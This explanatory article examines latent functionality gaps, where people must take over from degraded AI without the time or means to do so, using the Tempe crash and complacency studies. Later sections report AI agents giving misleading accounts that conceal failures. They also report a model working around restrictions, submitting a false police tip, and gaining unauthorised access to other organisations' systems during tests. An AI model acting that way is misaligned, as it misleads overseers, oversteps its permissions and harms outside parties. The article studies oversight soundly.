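# Latent functionality gaps: when people must step in for a degraded AI without the time or resources to do so

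## What a latent functionality gap is and where the idea comes from

A latent functionality gap is a hidden shortfall in a system that people and artificial intelligence (AI) operate together. When the AI performs a function worse than the system's designers expected, or stops working, a person must take over without the time or resources to do so. The name comes from Cummings (2023), *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, an article on how engineers should specify and test systems that contain AI. Researchers have studied the problem itself since at least the early 1980s in process plants and aircraft, where a machine does the routine work and a person stands by for the rest.

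Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, illustrates the idea with a crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators documented the crash almost to the tenth of a second, so it is useful for examining what the term covers and where it fits less well.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe. Experimental software from Uber's self-driving division was driving the car. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence.

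| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman about 350 feet ahead; label "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Label "other" (unknown object), standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Label "vehicle", standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Label "vehicle", moving along the next lane | Looking down |
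| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label "bicycle", standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label "bicycle", fully in the car's path; no room left to steer around it | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
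| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. It predicted where an object would go from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a car. Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as if it had just appeared. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. The engineers had also not included crossing the road as a possible goal for people away from a crosswalk, so the software could predict such a crossing only for someone it had continuously tracked and labelled as a pedestrian. By then Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing where there was no crosswalk.

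The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision but did not brake immediately. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second hold on braking, which the NTSB calls action suppression, for any emergency that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber said it added the hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently without need. During the hold, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The driver could take control in that time, but the system gave no warning that the hold had begun. At about 43 mph, the car travelled some 60 feet in that second. When the hold ended, braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent the collision. For that case, the engineers had programmed the car to alert the driver and slow gently, without braking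 hard to reduce the impact.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, which means checking an automated system less when it has been working well. Uber also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for ranking competing commands. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

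### Cummings's definition and its causal claim

Cummings traces such failures to requirements development, the early project stage when engineers write down what a system must do and assign each function to a person or a machine. If they overestimate the AI's capabilities at that stage, they create a latent functionality gap, in which people may unexpectedly have to step in for degraded AI and "may not have the resources or time to do so". Degraded AI here means an AI system that has stopped working or performs worse than its users rely on it to.

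The technical reason for the mistake is brittleness, the tendency of an AI system to fail abruptly on inputs or conditions unlike those it was built for. Neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, learn from examples, and Cummings observes that even slightly different presentations of the same thing can make them fail. In one demonstration she cites, a little tape on a speed limit sign made a Tesla aim for 85 mph instead of 35. She gave another example in a panel discussion that the National Academies later summarised. Cruise's robotaxis had performed well in one city, but this was a poor guide to how they would perform when the company expanded to San Francisco, because they had too little training on articulated buses, the long ones with a hinge in the middle.

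In Cummings's account, the gap begins when engineers give a function, such as recognising people on the road, to the AI. Because the AI now handles it, nobody specifies an alarm, a display, a training exercise or an extra colleague for the person who might one day have to perform it. The AI does well in tests that resemble its training data, but when conditions depart from that data, the function passes to whoever happens to be supervising. Cummings calls the root error overreliance, which means depending on an AI system more than its performance warrants. Users can also overrely on AI, but in this account the designers do so first.

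A gap can also open after a system is in service. As the world changes, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs can shift from what the model learned in training, which engineers call concept drift. Software updates can have a similar effect. An allocation of functions between people and the AI that was sound on the first day may therefore be wrong two years later, even though no one decided to change it.

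The Tempe crash seems to fit the idea only in part. Cummings blames two design decisions, which she writes "directly led" to the death. The designers chose not to alert the driver when the software struggled to identify a possible threat, and they gave the car no way to detect a distracted driver. The NTSB put the driver's inattention first. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. By that estimate, there was time to step in. The driver also had notice of her duty, since Uber's procedures made her responsible for acting in emergencies and told her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel. Uber knew that its software was experimental and would make mistakes. It seems to have overestimated the driver at least as much as the software, especially the ability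 of one employee, alone and rarely checked, to keep watching a car that nearly always drove itself correctly. Cummings's claim about the AI holds most clearly for people crossing outside crosswalks, because Uber trained its drivers to expect them but left them out of the goals it gave the software.

Her point about alerts is sound, but it depends on when the alert comes. A warning at the start of the hold would have given the driver 1.2 seconds. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had signaled that it was disengaging, and the same driver took manual control three seconds later. That is one undramatic case, but it suggests that 1.2 seconds was too little for someone who first had to look up. A useful warning needed to come earlier, while the software was still switching between labels, but its designers had not treated that switching as a sign of trouble. The trip log contains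 no sensor or system fault. For most of those 5.6 seconds this was a silent failure, meaning one that occurs without a warning from the system.

### Why "latent"

The word "latent" has a history in accident research. James Reason, a British psychologist, studied disasters such as the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, and distinguished two ways people contribute to them. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate effect, usually by someone at the front line such as a pilot or a control room operator. Latent failures, which later writing tends to call latent conditions, are decisions made before the accident whose damaging consequences can lie dormant for a long time. The consequences appear only when a latent failure combines with a local trigger, such as a technical fault, an unusual situation or an active failure, and breaks through the system's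 defences.

Most of what went wrong in Tempe was latent in this sense. Before the car set off that evening, its software already lost tracking history at each change of label and put a hold on braking, the Volvo system was inactive, and the decision had been made to send out one person instead of two. The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode before the night a woman crossed away from a crosswalk while the driver was looking at her phone. A good operating record is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists, because the AI may not yet have met conditions it can't handle, in which case no one has had to step in.

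### Bainbridge's ironies, and what learning systems add

The arrangement in the Uber car is an instance of supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. A takeover occurs when the task passes from the machine to the person. Supervisory control is now common outside roads and factories too. Software agents take a goal from a user, plan how to reach it, and carry out the plan by browsing websites, running code and editing documents, while the user supervises. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes oversight of such agents as supervision that allows people to recognise and address the agents' failures. It adds that a user who sets an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal, so what the agent does can differ from what the user intended.

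The classic criticism of the arrangement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns industrial plants. It describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and inefficient and wants to remove him from the system. The operator keeps the tasks the designer cannot automate, whether or not they suit a person or belong together. Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, calls them "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and says the operator often has little support for doing them.

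The operator's remaining tasks are, broadly, to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation undermines both. Operators who run a process by hand build a mental picture of its current state from their own recent predictions and decisions. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture. Someone who takes over suddenly has not formed it and can act only on minimal information. Their skills will also have declined from lack of use, although an abnormal process requires more skill than a normal one.

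Monitoring is also difficult. According to Bainbridge, laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can be used instead, but someone then has to notice when they fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the deviation is too large for the controls to correct. More fundamentally, engineers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. When a computer considers more variables and decides faster than any person could, the operator cannot check its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

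Bainbridge argues that the response to failures that develop within seconds and without warning has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. By that standard, the car should have responded automatically in the last 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash. A computer can make use of an interval that short. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. Uber has since removed the hold on braking.

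Bainbridge wrote about control systems that followed rules written by engineers. She argued from existing studies and plant experience and ran no experiment of her own. Forty years later, Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, took up the question for systems that learn their behaviour from data. She argues that the old problems carry over because they come from the change in the person's role, however engineers built the automation. She adds five ironies specific to AI. One of them, that AI is still not very intelligent, has dated quickly because it rests on the chatbots of early 2023, and later systems reason far better.

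Her other four ironies do not depend on the AI being weak. Learned behaviour does not follow rules that people can read, so even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system responds to. If the system goes on learning, a supervisor's understanding of it becomes outdated. Its blind spots are equally hard to see, which makes it difficult to decide when to use it. Fluent language removes cues that people normally use to judge how far to trust a statement, such as a visible source or a sign of doubt.

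The remaining irony is the most relevant to rescues. People usually compensate for an unreliable system by paying more attention when they feel unsure of what is going on, but a supervisor can lose track of events without feeling any need to look harder. To compensate, people must know when their situation awareness is poor, meaning their ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's own ratings of their situation awareness and objective measures of it. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported more complacency.

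Endsley draws what she calls the automation conundrum from three decades of such research. The more functions a system automates, and the more reliably it performs them, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. The conundrum is about how likely a rescue is to succeed once someone needs it. Better AI also makes rescues necessary less often, so total harm may well fall even while each remaining rescue becomes harder. Endsley also reports a related "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves performance in routine conditions but can make the outcome more catastrophic in unusual ones. Whether total harm falls depends on how often the AI fails and how bad an unrescued failure would be, so the answer will differ between a chatbot and an aircraft.

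### How the gap differs from related ideas

A latent functionality gap is different from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine. Endsley describes one way automation bias happens, in which people anchor on the AI's recommendation and then look for information that confirms it. Suppose a radiologist has the time and skill to find a tumour but misses it because the software marked the scan as clear. Now suppose the software stops working on a busy night, when the hospital has two radiologists for the work of six. Nobody has accepted bad advice, but the scans go unread. Only the second case involves a latent functionality gap. The two problems can still occur together, since a person who accepts a wrong output has also failed to notice that the AI has degraded.

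A latent functionality gap is different from what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Cummings also published *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps* (2025). In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no one is morally responsible for harm that AI has caused, because no one had the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. Philosophers disagree about whether such situations arise. Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also rejects the thesis that autonomous AI creates a gap. A latent functionality gap concerns whether anyone can prevent the harm, and it may exist even when many people are to blame. In Tempe, for example, the NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, found failings by the driver,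 Uber, the pedestrian and the Arizona transport department.

Law can fill one gap and leave the other open. A commentary in the JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, observes that rules such as the European Union's AI Act require a human overseer for high-risk systems but do not ensure that the overseer has the capacity to oversee. Such rules make someone answerable for a failure, but whether that person could have stopped it depends on the design.

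Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a related idea, the "Capability–Comprehension Gap", in which assisted performance improves over time while the user's own ability to explain, verify or intervene declines. They argue that people must keep a minimum understanding of the work they hand to AI. This change occurs in the user and can happen while the AI is working perfectly. It could be one cause of a latent functionality gap, alongside causes unrelated to comprehension, such as short deadlines or thin staffing.

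### What the new term adds

Researchers already called much of this being "out of the loop," which happens when a person has been monitoring a task rather than doing it and is therefore slower or worse at resuming it. Endsley cites extensive evidence of this, including a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and interacting with it correctly.

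Unlike "out of the loop", which describes a person's condition, Cummings's term describes a property of a design. The gap exists before anyone begins a shift, and a reviewer could in principle find it in the documents. The term also covers a supervisor who is alert and understands the situation but cannot act because eleven other machines need attention at the same time.

Cummings also differs from Bainbridge, and this difference may be the more important one. Bainbridge's designer knows which tasks he failed to automate and leaves them to the operator with too little help, whereas the designer in Cummings believes the task is automated. The task is therefore on nobody's list of human duties, and checking that list more carefully won't reveal it. Brittle AI makes this mistake easier to make because the people who built the system don't know the limits of what it can do.

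The idea is still undeveloped as a scientific proposal. The article by Cummings is a short perspective piece that sets out fourteen considerations for engineers writing requirements, most of them open research questions. It offers no measure or test of a latent functionality gap, and its main example is a crash that does not fully fit the definition. After any failed rescue, one could also say that the designers must have overestimated the AI, and an explanation that fits every accident in hindsight cannot help predict them. To use the concept in advance, someone would have to list the functions that the AI might stop performing, estimate the time, skill and staff that each would then require, and compare those estimates with what is available.

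### What a rescue requires

Such a comparison needs a view of what a successful rescue consists of. It has five requirements.

Someone must notice that the AI has degraded. In Tempe, the driver didn't notice, and the software gave her no help until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The person must then understand the situation well enough to choose a sensible action. A driver who looks up and sees someone in the headlights needs little explanation, but an engineer whose plant has been compensating for a hidden leak since the morning needs much more.

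The person must act within the time budget, which is the interval between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. The NTSB calculated that the Uber car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. To stop short of the pedestrian, it therefore had to start braking within about 3.5 seconds of the software first detecting her, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site, when an attentive driver would have seen her.

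The person must have the skill to do by hand what the machine was doing. Skill, attention and understanding together make up operator readiness, which is a person's ability to take over successfully at a given moment. Readiness can change from one minute to the next, so a licence or training certificate showing that someone could once do the task doesn't establish that they can take over now.

Finally, there must be enough people. One supervisor may be able to handle one failure but not ten at once. This applies both to reading scans and to remote assistance, in which a distant human worker advises an automated vehicle that has sent a request for help. It also applies to a fallback, the way a service continues by hand or in reduced form when the AI cannot be used, because manual work generally takes more people than supervising the AI did.

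The rescue can fail if any one of the five requirements is not met, however well the others are met. If each were met nine times out of ten, independently of the rest, the rescue would succeed only about 59 percent of the time. In practice the requirements are not independent, since a person who notices the problem late also has less time to understand it and act.

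## Noticing that the AI has degraded

The driver in Tempe was looking at a phone, but people also miss failures while they are trying to watch. Attention fades during a long watch, people overlook what they don't expect, and they check a machine less after it has worked well for a while. Some failures also have no signs that the person watching can see.

### Long watches and rare events

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, began studying fading attention in the 1940s because wartime radar operators were missing signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and report the rare times it jumped two steps at once. Within the first half hour, they were missing more of the jumps. His work is the basis for the half-hour limit that Bainbridge applied to control rooms.

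Operators were traditionally made to log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that a person can copy out a number without taking it in. Another suggestion was to give operators more events to respond to. Bainbridge thought that making the computer fail more often would be the wrong way to do this, because operators would stop trusting it, and distrust can also make performance worse. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

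What people notice also depends on what they expect to find. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists searched a chest scan for lung nodules. Researchers had added a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla to the scan, and 83 percent of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked straight at it. In another study that Shin cites, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma. A camera that tracks a supervisor's eyes, which might have caught the driver in Tempe, would not have shown that radiologists looking straight at the gorilla had missed it.

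The better an AI has performed, the less its supervisor expects it to fail. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Three psychologists tested this idea a decade later.

### The 1993 flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants managed the fuel by hand and did a manual tracking task, which required continuous small corrections to stay on target. An automated routine watched the simulated aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any that it missed.

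The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others.

The constant condition included people whose routine was constantly poor, so people may check less because a machine is steady, not only because it has a good record. A supervisor has no reason to look again at a machine that behaves the same way for 20 minutes, but does have a reason if it visibly gets better and worse.

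The researchers also had people do the monitoring with no other task. They then detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So people could see the failures, but missed them when tracking and fuel management competed for their attention. This result doesn't contradict Mackworth, because each session lasted only about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch effectively. The experiment doesn't show how the same people would have done over an eight-hour shift.

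An experiment this short also needs failures every few minutes to measure anything, but supervisors of systems in real use may go months between failures. If rare failures are harder to notice, the simulation probably understates the problem.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In a more recent experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform, at their usual rates, to do a task close to their ordinary work. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

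Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to one of four conditions: no AI, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, or a near-perfect one that simply reported the known answer. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their AI was. The first twelve applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, he analysed the remaining 32 applications per person, 5,184 decisions in all. Adding his estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI gives these results:

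| AI assistance | AI's own accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Worse AI | about 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Near-perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The groups differed most clearly in how long they spent on each application. Compared with recruiters without AI, those with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer, and those with the better AI spent no longer. The gap between the two AI groups is far too large to plausibly be due to chance. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they clicked to open more information, so recruiters with the worse AI seem to have thought for longer without looking up much more.

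The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence, and the worse AI's users scored 0.21 points higher (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). He reports that the effect came from experienced recruiters, but the estimates for less experienced recruiters are too imprecise to establish that the effect differs with experience. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from the Harvard centre where Dell'Acqua worked, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time spent but not for accuracy.

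Collins (2024) makes a more basic criticism in *Human-AI collaboration*. He argues that, on a simple prediction task, it would be better to remove the recruiters than to make them more attentive, because the better AI alone would have been right 85 percent of the time and the recruiters lowered that to 74 percent. He also points out that the groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording could have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result.

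The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how many errors recruiters caught. Recruiters with the better AI rejected its advice on about 26 of every 100 applications. Their final accuracy was 74 percent, so they must have corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors and replaced about 18 correct recommendations with wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, recruiters with the worse AI corrected about 24 of its 25 errors and replaced about 23 correct recommendations with wrong ones. That catch rate is suspiciously high, and the averages may be too rough to support it. But the calculation shows why the share of errors caught is a poor measure by itself, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Noticing requires telling the AI's bad outputs from its good ones, and neither group of recruiters did that well.

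### Whether complacency is a fault

The word "complacency" implies that a person who missed a failure was at fault, which can be unfair. Someone with three tasks has to divide their attention among them, and if a machine does one of the three well, checking it as often as the other two would be wasteful. Such a person will sometimes miss a failure, but the miss doesn't prove that they checked too little.

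Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, developed alongside the experiment, makes the objection precise. A reviewer uses the AI's signal about a candidate to work out the probability, *P*, that the candidate is good. The reviewer can follow the signal, which gives the right answer with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Or they can investigate, which always gives the right answer but takes effort *C*, a number between 0 and ½. Investigating is worthwhile only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the reviewer accepts any recommendation that is at least 90 percent likely to be right.

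A more accurate AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, so more recommendations pass without investigation, and some of those are wrong. The combined accuracy of reviewer and AI therefore follows a U shape. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because the reviewer investigates everything, and when the AI never errs, but lower in between. The left side of the U depends on the assumption that investigating always works, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. The recruiters without AI were right only 72 percent of the time.

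The reviewer in this model weighs the cost of checking against the chance of being wrong, and checks a sensible amount given their own interests. But *C* includes only the reviewer's cost, and an error may hurt someone else far more. A recruiter with a $20 bonus at stake may reasonably check much less than the applicant needs.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) accepts part of the objection. It concludes that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, and that the two overlap. In this account, complacency is a pattern in how people distribute attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. The 1993 experiment supports this view, since people detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. A person can have good reasons for attending to the tracking task and still miss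 the malfunction.

This account defends supervisors against blame, but the misses are still harmful. It also places some of the responsibility on whoever decides how many jobs the supervisor has. An employer could improve detection by taking the other jobs away, but would then lose much of the labour saving that the automation was meant to provide. The account fits some cases badly. The driver in Tempe had no competing duty when she watched television, although Uber had removed the second crew member who might have noticed.

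*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats overreliance as something a person does, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer who accepts insecure code from an AI has overrelied on it, whether or not they trusted it. Investigators who use this definition can establish that overreliance occurred without deciding whether anyone was careless.

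### Fewer errors, caught less often

Neither experiment shows that worse AI is safer. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 10,000 cases and its reviewers catch half of them, so 10 get through. A better AI makes only 5 errors in the same number of cases, but its reviewers have grown less watchful and catch only one, so 4 get through. In this invented example, total harm falls by 60 percent even though the chance that any given error gets through rises from 50 to 80 percent.

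Even if the reviewers stopped checking, the better AI would lead to fewer harmful errors here, 5 instead of 10. In general, better AI increases the number of harmful errors only if the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the total number of errors shrinks. Reviewers who already miss half of the errors can at most double the share they miss. An AI that makes a quarter as many errors will therefore cause less harm, as long as the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones.

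If the easy mistakes disappear first, the 4 errors that get through with the better AI could each do more damage than each of the 10 that got through before. Once they are two and a half times as harmful, the total harm is the same. Errors can also arrive together. If conditions change and the better AI suddenly makes 500 errors in a week, reviewers who catch a fifth will let 400 through, compared with 250 for reviewers who catch half. But catching 100 errors in a week would probably alert someone that the AI had degraded.

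The example also shows how a reviewer's experience misleads them. Someone who reviews 100 cases a day alongside the first AI catches an error about every ten working days. With the better AI, they catch one every 100 working days, or roughly every five months. They miss four in five errors without knowing it, so the AI looks almost faultless to them, and checking it seems even less worthwhile than it is.

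### Silent failures

Automatic control that compensates for a fault can hide it even from people who look hard, unlike the failures discussed so far. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a fixed level and the tank starts to leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level stays where it should be. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening while the operator's main reading remains steady. The level begins to drop only when the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

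Bainbridge concluded from cases like this that the automatic system should also watch for unusual movements in the variables it controls, such as a valve working harder than usual, and that it should fail obviously. She counted graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually instead of collapsing, as an advantage of people that designers should not copy in computers. Engineers often admire it, but a gradual decline is hard to spot for whoever is monitoring the system.

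AI systems that write reports can also fail silently by leaving something out. Shin tested this with 64 short radiology scenarios, each containing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When instructed to report all clinically significant findings, four language models mentioned the life-threatening one nearly every time. When instructed to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8 percent of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent.

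The models could evidently recognise the danger, since they reported it when the instruction was broad. Shin generated the scenarios from templates, so the percentages may not carry over to real hospital reports. The effect of narrowing the instruction also ranged from almost nothing to complete omission across all seven models, and one leading model still reliably reported the danger.

A doctor who reads a thorough work-up of the nodule has no sign that anything is missing. To notice the omission, the doctor would have to examine the scan independently, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Shin suggests that the model's omission and the reader's complacency can compound each other. The reader does not have to be the only check, however. In a test on 24 scenarios, a second AI given an open-ended instruction to look for missing findings found all of them.

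### Approving what an agent does

Monitoring an AI agent resembles the task in the 1993 simulation, because the person overseeing the agent is usually also trying to get their own work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the evidence on how people monitor agents. Many agents stop to ask for permission before certain actions. Users who face one such prompt after another develop what researchers call approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

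To judge each prompt properly, a user also has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what the next action might lead to. The agent's record would help, but it is long and technical, and the agent produces it faster than anyone can read. Experienced software developers therefore use shortcuts, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. They rely on the agent's plan to tell them what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or makes a mistake that the tests don't cover.

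Interrupting an agent is harder than answering its prompts, because the user has to decide when to look. Mitchell and colleagues report that watching an agent in real time can help people spot mistakes early, but that users often cannot keep up. They criticise guidance from AI companies that relies on instructions at the start of a task and on the agent to bring the user back in. An agent that has not recognised its own mistake has no reason to ask about it. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their work, including ones that conceal failures.

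Much of this evidence comes from developers describing their own work, so it is better at showing how approval becomes a habit than how often people approve something harmful. Companies commonly train models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if companies treat careless approvals as signs of good work, poor oversight could affect the next model too.

Incident reports give a broader but cruder picture. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as companies deployed more AI, but their share of all reported incidents held up without rising as much. This pattern would fit growing use of AI better than people becoming much less careful. But an incident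 database can't settle this, because it contains few of the errors that someone caught in time.

### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case.

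The police did not know until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. The spam screening had kept the tip from doing harm, though no one had realised that an AI wrote it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action the company had found, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction when it should stop. Much like the controller on the leaking tank, a persistent model makes failures harder to notice, because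 its supervisor sees what looks like a finished task instead of the sign of trouble that stopping would have given.

Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious case. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Staff found the fourth incident, from January, in that set.

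Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. In this case, people preparing files for an outside reviewer noticed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which would take a person about 77 working years at one transcript a minute. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, although four incidents is a small test. Each of these searches took place after the models had acted, too late for anyone to step in.

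## Understanding the situation after a long spell of monitoring

A supervisor may hear an alarm at once and still not know how to respond. An action that fixes one fault can make another worse, so the supervisor has to work out which fault has occurred. In a 2000 talk, Endsley distinguished two parts of the out-of-the-loop problem, detecting that a system has failed and understanding its state. The pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 detected a problem within seconds, but they never understood what was happening to the aircraft.

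### The picture an operator carries

The manual operators Bainbridge describes came in early to form a picture of the process that combined readings with predictions of what it would do next.

An operator who opened a cooling valve ten minutes ago expects the temperature to be falling by now, so a rising temperature stands out. Someone who watched a computer open the same valve sees the same temperature but may have no expectation to compare it with. A good display can give that person the current numbers at the moment of takeover, but the expectations take longer to form.

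How much this matters depends on the process. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown workable if the plant can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. An aircraft in flight doesn't allow that, because someone has to keep it stable while looking for the fault.

Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. In the cooling valve example, perception is noticing that the temperature is 90 degrees and rising, comprehension is realising that the valve is open but no coolant is flowing, and projection is expecting the vessel to reach its safe limit in about six minutes. A person can have perception without the other two. Researchers often measure all three by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants what was going on.

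Situation awareness also draws on a mental model, which is a person's lasting knowledge of how a system works. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* explains that people use mental models to direct their attention and to combine separate readings into an understanding. An engineer can have an excellent mental model of a plant and still not know what it has been doing for the past few hours. The same article suggests that automation makes awareness more variable. A driver using an autopilot may sometimes know more about the surroundings, because they have more chance to look around, and at other times know much less. High average awareness doesn't help if the automation fails when the driver's awareness is low.

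### Slower decisions after a failure

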